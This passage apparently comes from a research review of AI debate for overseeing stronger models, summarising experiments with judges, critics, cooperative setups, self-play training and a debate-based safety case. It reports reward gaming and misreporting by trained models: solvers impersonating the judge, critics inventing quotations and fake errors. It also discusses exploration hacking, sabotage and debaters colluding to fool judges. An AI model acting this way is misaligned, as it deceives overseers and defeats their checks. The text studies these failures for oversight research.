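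| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small model, are statistically significant. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is not quite significant (p = 0.068), and that model did at least as badly after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Most of these judges had little room to improve, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data. If a judge is already right nine times out of ten, debate can correct only one answer in ten, while a clever argument could overturn any of the other nine. The people in the same study started near 50% accuracy, so they had much more room.

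The researchers tried to make the models more like uninformed people by instructing some of them to hold a false view of the topic. Among judges given the false view, the effect of debate varied widely. It raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the same prompt told the judge to stay true to the assigned view and to revise it if the reasons were strong enough. A judge that ignored the debate may have been following the first instruction.

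Rahman and colleagues got a better result when they gave GPT-4o the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other traits of their human participants. With these personas, and with debaters that knew about them, the model was right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for the participants themselves. It isn't clear why playing a person with opinions would improve a model's judgement, and a single result is weak evidence that it does.

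Panels of AI judges helped only when their members differed. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies that did not have to agree, minorities gave up correct views more often than wrong ones. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in a panel of seven judges with different models and personas.

### A critic that knows better than the judge

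*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the clearest account of when debate helps an AI judge. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with answers that can be checked against tests or hidden solutions. A proposer writes a solution and defends it. A critic reads the solution, states whether it agrees, and argues for that view. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct.

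The baseline is the same proposer without a critic. The proposer chooses its own answer, so this baseline is harder to beat than consultancy with assigned answers. Elasky and colleagues score the judge with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If three quarters of the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 43%.

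They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the matter itself, for example by tracing the program on a test input. The table shows how often this happened and the gain in macro-F1 from adding the critic.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in points | Judge checks without critic | Judge checks with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
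| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. The range for the larger Qwen pair comes from using two different judge prompts, and the lower figure is the safer estimate.

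In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. The judges in those pairs also stopped checking once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise what the two sides had argued. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic that is better than the judge and a judge that checks the criticism. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and the researchers present the rule as a hypothesis. The rule is easy to apply, because a developer can measure both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on debate.

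The improvement came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct ones about as often as before. A second proposer working independently didn't have this effect on the programming problems, so the gain there didn't come only from using more computing power.

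Nearly all of the debate's effect on the judges came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the three pairs reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. For judging a finished answer, one independent critique seems to be enough, and it takes much less computation than a debate.

The experiment also wasn't a zero-sum contest, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and both could win. It therefore supports getting a second opinion from a capable model, rather than making two models compete. The judges that improved ended up within three points of the critic's score, as if they had mostly adopted its opinion. That works well when the critic is honest. If the critic tried to mislead, the judge would have to rely on its own checking, and these experiments didn't include such a critic.

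### The case for cooperation

If most of debate's benefit comes from an honest second opinion, perhaps two models should help each other find the truth. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave each question to two strong models and kept only those on which the models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the cause of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then decided which answer was right.

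| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Debate therefore did no better than showing judges only the two answers. It did worse than giving them two separate arguments with no replies, which suggests that the rebuttals confused these judges. No debater had to defend an answer it didn't believe, so forced lying can't explain the poor result.

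Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, models and judges. Its advantage averaged 21 points when GLM-4.6 worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4 points when GPT-4o worked with Claude Sonnet 4. When Jiang and colleagues grouped the second pair's judges by ability, debate beat cooperation by about three points among the stronger judges.

The judge had little effect on the result in the cooperative version. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two main judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The figure of 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the two models agreed on the right answer. Always believing the better model of each pair would have given 64.6%, though the judge would have needed to know which model was better. The sample also excludes every question on which both models began with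 the same wrong answer. On those questions, two cooperative models would have had no disagreement to resolve, and a rival told to attack the answer might have helped.

Chen and colleagues, who proved that competitive debate can be uninformative in the worst case, compared three sets of instructions on a different task. Two models examined a response written by GPT-4 and had to say whether it contained a mistake. The first set told them to argue opposite sides, the second to seek consensus, and the third to supply missing evidence and concede good points. Chen and colleagues scored each version by F2, which combines the share of real mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that are real, and gives more weight to the first.

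GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 debated, and GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge. Over ten runs, competition averaged 62.1, consensus 82.1 and collaboration 83.5, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. In a single run with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as partners, competition scored 24.9.

These differences may partly reflect the use of F2, which gives little weight to false alarms. If half the responses contained a mistake, a program that flagged all of them would score 83. A competitive debate always gives the judge a defence of the response, so she is likely to flag fewer responses, both correct and mistaken, and F2 heavily penalises missed mistakes. In a single run with the same two models, collaboration led competition by 30 points on F2 and by a smaller but still large 16 points on F1, which weights the two parts of the score equally.

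The collaborative version also had advantages besides cooperation. It checked quotations against the source and skipped the debate when the models agreed at the outset. Chen and colleagues added the second feature to competitive debate, which improved but still did worse than the collaborative version. They also had an independent rater check the claims in the transcripts against the evidence. Contradicted claims were most common in competitive debates, and supported claims were most common in collaborative ones. This is fairly direct evidence that telling a model to win makes it say more false things.

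Neither study shows that cooperation is safer. The models cooperated because the prompt told them to, and they had no reason to deceive anyone. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants reason in good faith, and suggest that debate and cooperation would be similarly vulnerable to a consultant that didn't. But cooperation looks more vulnerable, because a dishonest consultant would only have to persuade its partner, and the judge would then approve the answer almost automatically. In a debate, the partner keeps objecting, which helps if the judge can follow the objection.

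### What explains the disagreements

The results disagree partly because the judges lacked different things. Verified quotations can give a judge who cannot see a story the facts she needs, but a judge who can see the whole problem and cannot solve it needs reasoning she can follow. This fits the mathematics experiment, in which advisers' reasons helped listeners on the easy problems but did very little on the hard ones.

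The gap in ability between judge and debaters also seems to matter. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the weakest judge did not benefit from debate, the two in the middle gained a little or broke even, and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse with debate than alone on the questions with no hidden text. People don't fit this pattern neatly, because they improved even though they were presumably further from Claude Opus 4.5 in ability than any of the AI judges were, at least on these topics. Kenton and colleagues suspect that language models have had too little practice at judging debates, since developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. If so, some of the poor results with AI judges are due more to the judges than to debate, and training them to judge might help.

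Longer debates did not help AI judges. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Chen and colleagues found that extra rounds made competitive debate worse and made little difference to the collaborative version. These results are awkward for the theory, which relies on each challenge in the later rounds to bring the dispute closer to something the judge can check. But none of these experiments forced the debaters to do that. The debaters exchanged short essays, and the judge read them all and formed an overall impression. A dishonest debater could survive that kind of debate quite easily by repeating a false claim and complaining about the opponent's tone.

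The debaters were also poor at lying, since their developers had trained them partly to be honest. In the experiments with verified quotations, a model assigned the wrong answer would often concede, and the researchers chose the most plausible wrong answers partly to reduce this. An honest debater therefore often faced a weak opponent, and a model that had learned to win would be much harder to beat.

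## Training AI systems to win debates

A model that is only prompted to compete has no way of getting better at winning. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. OpenAI suggested in 2018 that two debaters could improve by playing against each other, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go by playing against itself. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a debater that keeps getting better at winning should end up telling the truth.

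The theorems about debate mostly describe debaters who already play the best available strategy, so they don't establish that training AI systems to win debates makes them tell the truth. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward. The model drifts towards whatever earns slightly more than its present behaviour, so it can get stuck in habits that no small change would improve, even if a very different way of arguing would win more often. It can also find the judge's weaknesses before it gets any better at finding the truth.

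Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of mathematics problems, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model receives a reward of 1 for each accepted answer, its average reward is 0.69. Learning to solve 75% of the problems would raise this to 0.725. Learning a confident manner that gets 80% of its wrong answers accepted would raise it to 0.87, even if the model solved no more problems. Training will favour the confident manner. But if a rival exposed the manner well enough to bring acceptance of wrong answers back to 20%, the model would have to get better at mathematics to increase its reward.

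### Early training runs with hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters, which did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the first clear gain. The debaters were copies of a small Llama 3 model arguing about a story that the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and a program played out the rest of the debate after each. Training then pushed the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

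Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. When they trained a model as a lone consultant, it became more persuasive but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself. The debaters' success also carried over to a second judge much better than the consultant's did, which suggests that the consultant had learned the quirks of the first judge.

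Refutation seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after reading a debate, and 75% after reading two consultants who hadn't seen each other's speeches. Debates with one round, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two. The experiment also couldn't show that winning teaches a model to choose true answers, because the experimenters assigned the sides and a debater could only learn to argue better for the answer it was given.

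### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the model choose its answer and hid nothing from the judge. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model in two roles: a solver that writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained during the run. If a share r of the judge's votes accept the solution, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

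The judge can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of the run a weaker model oversees a stronger one. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

They compared debate with the same training without a critic, in which the judge reads only the solution. In a third version, the solver was rewarded for matching the true answer, which shows roughly what it could have learned from a perfect judge. The table gives the solver's highest accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

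| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears the critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, gaining 2.1 of 4.7 points. That percentage is rough because the figure for true answers comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is higher at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

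The more important difference came after the peak. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Unlike accuracy, it does not reward a judge for accepting everything.

Without a critic, this coefficient fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

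With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The solver still took shortcuts, but the impersonation did not appear. This stability probably matters more to a developer than the two extra points. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, the developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop training if accuracy falls after the peak.

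Kenton and colleagues also found a reason why models may come to rely on tricks so easily. A model that learned from true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for a model that learned from the judge. They suspect that the judge makes the same mistakes on every kind of problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each kind. If so, a model that sees a trick work on a few problems could learn to use it everywhere.

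Two players that learn together can also cycle, each dropping an old tactic and later rediscovering it, while the win rate stays level and training looks stable. To check for this, the researchers paired solvers and critics from different stages of training. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear sign of cycling. Training had apparently settled below the level that true answers made possible, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why.

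### Why the critic had to be brief

These results depend on limiting the length of the critic's statements. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards long texts by writing longer and longer attacks, and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed.

The rewards make this outcome unsurprising. The critic earns as much for getting a right solution rejected as for getting a wrong one rejected, and it has the advantage of seeing the solution before it writes its attack. Once the critic nearly always wins, the solver has almost nothing to learn from. If the judge votes to accept right solutions 2% of the time and wrong ones 1% of the time, all eight votes will go against 85% of the right solutions and 92% of the wrong ones, so the solver usually earns nothing, whether its solution is right or wrong.

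Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. With 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy held up.

The 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error to a weak judge. In the theory of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic only has to say which step is false, which takes a few words. But this assumes that the judge can check the step once she knows where to look. If she can't, a short critique works worst for the errors that need the most explanation.

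Even the brief critics did not become honest. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and it often did early in training, but by late in training it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. It ended up behaving the same way when the researchers instead told it to find the strongest evidence against the solution, so the reward shaped its behavior more than the instructions did.

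Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics before a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy also rose, ending between the level reached with the judge alone and the level reached with true answers. But the judge got much worse, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In debates with a second round, the critic sometimes agreed with the solver at first, then attacked in the final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

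A solver can improve even while its judge deteriorates. Suppose the judge once accepted 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and now accepts 30% and 5%. It makes far more mistakes, but it still rewards right solutions at six times the rate of wrong ones. The solver keeps improving as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. But the judge's verdicts would be useless for telling whether a particular answer was right.

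Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difference in problems. Wells and colleagues used easier problems that their model could already solve and judge well, so they limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models. These differences may explain part of the contrast, but the word limit looks at least as important, because without it the DeepMind critic also overwhelmed the judge.

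### Whether winning teaches honesty

In these experiments, rivalry made the solver more honest, but only in the sense that it gave more correct final answers than it did without a rival. Rivalry did not make the critic tell the truth.

Kenton and colleagues consider the critic's lies compatible with the method as long as the solver's first answer is correct. After training, a developer would keep only that answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They were still disappointed by what the critic wrote, which included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" error.

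One difficulty with discarding the critic is that it is the same model as the solver. Kenton and colleagues hope debate will prevent a harm in which a model that earns rewards by getting round its instructions on coding tasks comes to treat any means as acceptable elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for bluffing as a critic might become more willing to bluff in other roles, though the study did not test for this. Training two separate models would reduce the risk but double the memory needed.

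In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong final answers. At first it did, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it began to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as an ordinary solver. This happened with or without a critic, so the improvement came mostly from the reward rather than the rivalry. After the peak, the critic again helped keep the judge reliable. An instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment, and a model that had acquired a hidden aim through earlier training might be much harder to correct.

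### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve problems itself. This judge did worst when it read only the solution, better when it also read the critique, and best when the solver could reply to the critic. With the reply, its performance started lower than the ordinary judge's had with a single critique but declined at a similar rate, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge. Adding the reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge.

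This fits the original argument for debate, that a judge who can do less alone gains more from the exchange. But the critic, facing the handicapped judge, invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver answered with capital letters and accusations of its own. This was not much like an orderly narrowing of the dispute. A program could catch an invented quotation by comparing it with the solution, as the software did in the hidden-story experiments, but a false claim about what a problem means would be harder to catch automatically.

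When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the handicapped judge, the critic made up arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. The judge believed many of the made-up errors, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without dishonest instructions.

### Whether the critic needs to learn

Training a critic is expensive, so it matters whether a fixed one is good enough. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, studies this question more cheaply, without training any models. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every solution-critique pair. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver submitted the best of n solutions and the critic submitted the best of m critiques, where "best"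 means most likely to win.

The judge's scores rank the 50 solutions from 1 (worst) to 50 (best). If n solutions are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the best of them has rank k with probability (k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ. The top-ranked solution is selected 18% of the time with ten draws, compared with 2% with one draw, so raising n simulates stronger training.

When the judge was given only the solution, selecting the solutions it rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles but lowered it on programming problems, where those solutions were less often right. Adding a critic countered this effect, but submitting the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference. A further reply from the solver helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, and choosing the best reply had no measurable added benefit.

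If an untrained critic does as well as one selected to win, the benefit comes from having a second opinion. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, it mostly did, which, taken at face value, weakens the case for zero-sum rivalry. The DeepMind team concluded the opposite and considers it essential to train the critic together with the model it criticizes. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than no critic.

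A difference in method could explain this. Training can produce a new tactic that works on every question, but selecting among 50 solutions can't. A solver trained for long against a fixed critic may learn to exploit it, just as it exploits a fixed judge, whereas a critic that is also learning can adapt. Arcadia's sample was also small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit. Its critics couldn't reason privately, and they often listed several imaginary flaws before finding the real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. The question is still open, but the DeepMind experiment is closer to how a developer would use debate.

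Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers while keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Since it could recognise errors, the harder part was convincing a judge whose verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

Some alternatives to a critic did worse. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation of the judge than showing it one. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. A more promising change is to have the judge work out its own answer first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that this cut the rate at which a judge accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. But the judge must be able to answer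 the question, because a judge that trusts its own wrong answer would reject right solutions along with wrong ones.

### What developers would need before relying on it

Kenton and colleagues present their debate research as a step towards future training. They think AI judges are most needed for tasks that no program can mark, such as writing or open-ended research. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging individual answers. Arcadia Alignment likewise expects laboratories to become more likely to train with methods like debate. Neither group reports that a released model was trained this way.

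Buhl, Pfau and colleagues worked out what a developer would have to show in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their imagined system is a research agent inside an AI company that might sabotage its work, for example by faking results. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, delivers a paper, and then the developer resets everything. The argument rests on four claims:

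1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do noticeably better with any other strategy, including ones very unlike its own.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. That fraction stays small in use, because debates about the agent's answers and actions continue and the developer keeps retraining it.
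4. A few errors cannot cause serious harm in this setting.

Training results bear most directly on the first claim, which is hard to establish. A developer can see that rewards have stopped rising, but this shows only that small changes no longer help. A model might also engage in exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding certain successful strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a critic might never use a good counterargument, and the developer would then see a stable debate in which neither side had really been tested.

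Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks, but consider none of them reliable yet. One is to keep the first debater fixed and continue training its opponent. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it was not holding back. The DeepMind team took a limited step toward this check by pairing solvers with critics from later stages. The results showed that learning had slowed, but couldn't rule out a strategy that neither side had ever tried.

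The second claim requires rules that make honesty the best strategy for debaters of realistic ability. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which removes the reward for obfuscated arguments if the honest side's argument is stable. This may be difficult in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with that method on long reasoning tasks and report misaligned incentives, even though the rewards were designed to match the theory. The DeepMind runs also fail to meet Buhl and colleagues' condition that both debaters be honest in equilibrium, because the critic settled into quibbling and exaggeration.

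The last two claims also depend on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, an average of 0.1% of them are harmful, and sabotage requires 20 harmful actions. The average run would contain only one, but over 50 runs the agent could take 50 harmful actions, all in a single run. The developer would therefore need a limit that holds within each run. Buhl and colleagues try to provide one by using debates to assess every action and by retraining at short intervals, and they would release a paper only if it passed repeated debates. These safeguards share a judge, so an error that reliably fools her would get past all of them.

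Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the overall argument was "not strong with current techniques". The DeepMind study has since supplied some of the missing evidence by showing that training with a rival can keep a weak judge useful for longer. But the study used problems with one right answer, and its models were, as far as anyone could tell, too weak or too well behaved to hold back deliberately. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that models which were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. A developer would therefore have to start debate training before a model acquired aims that gave it a reason to lose on purpose.
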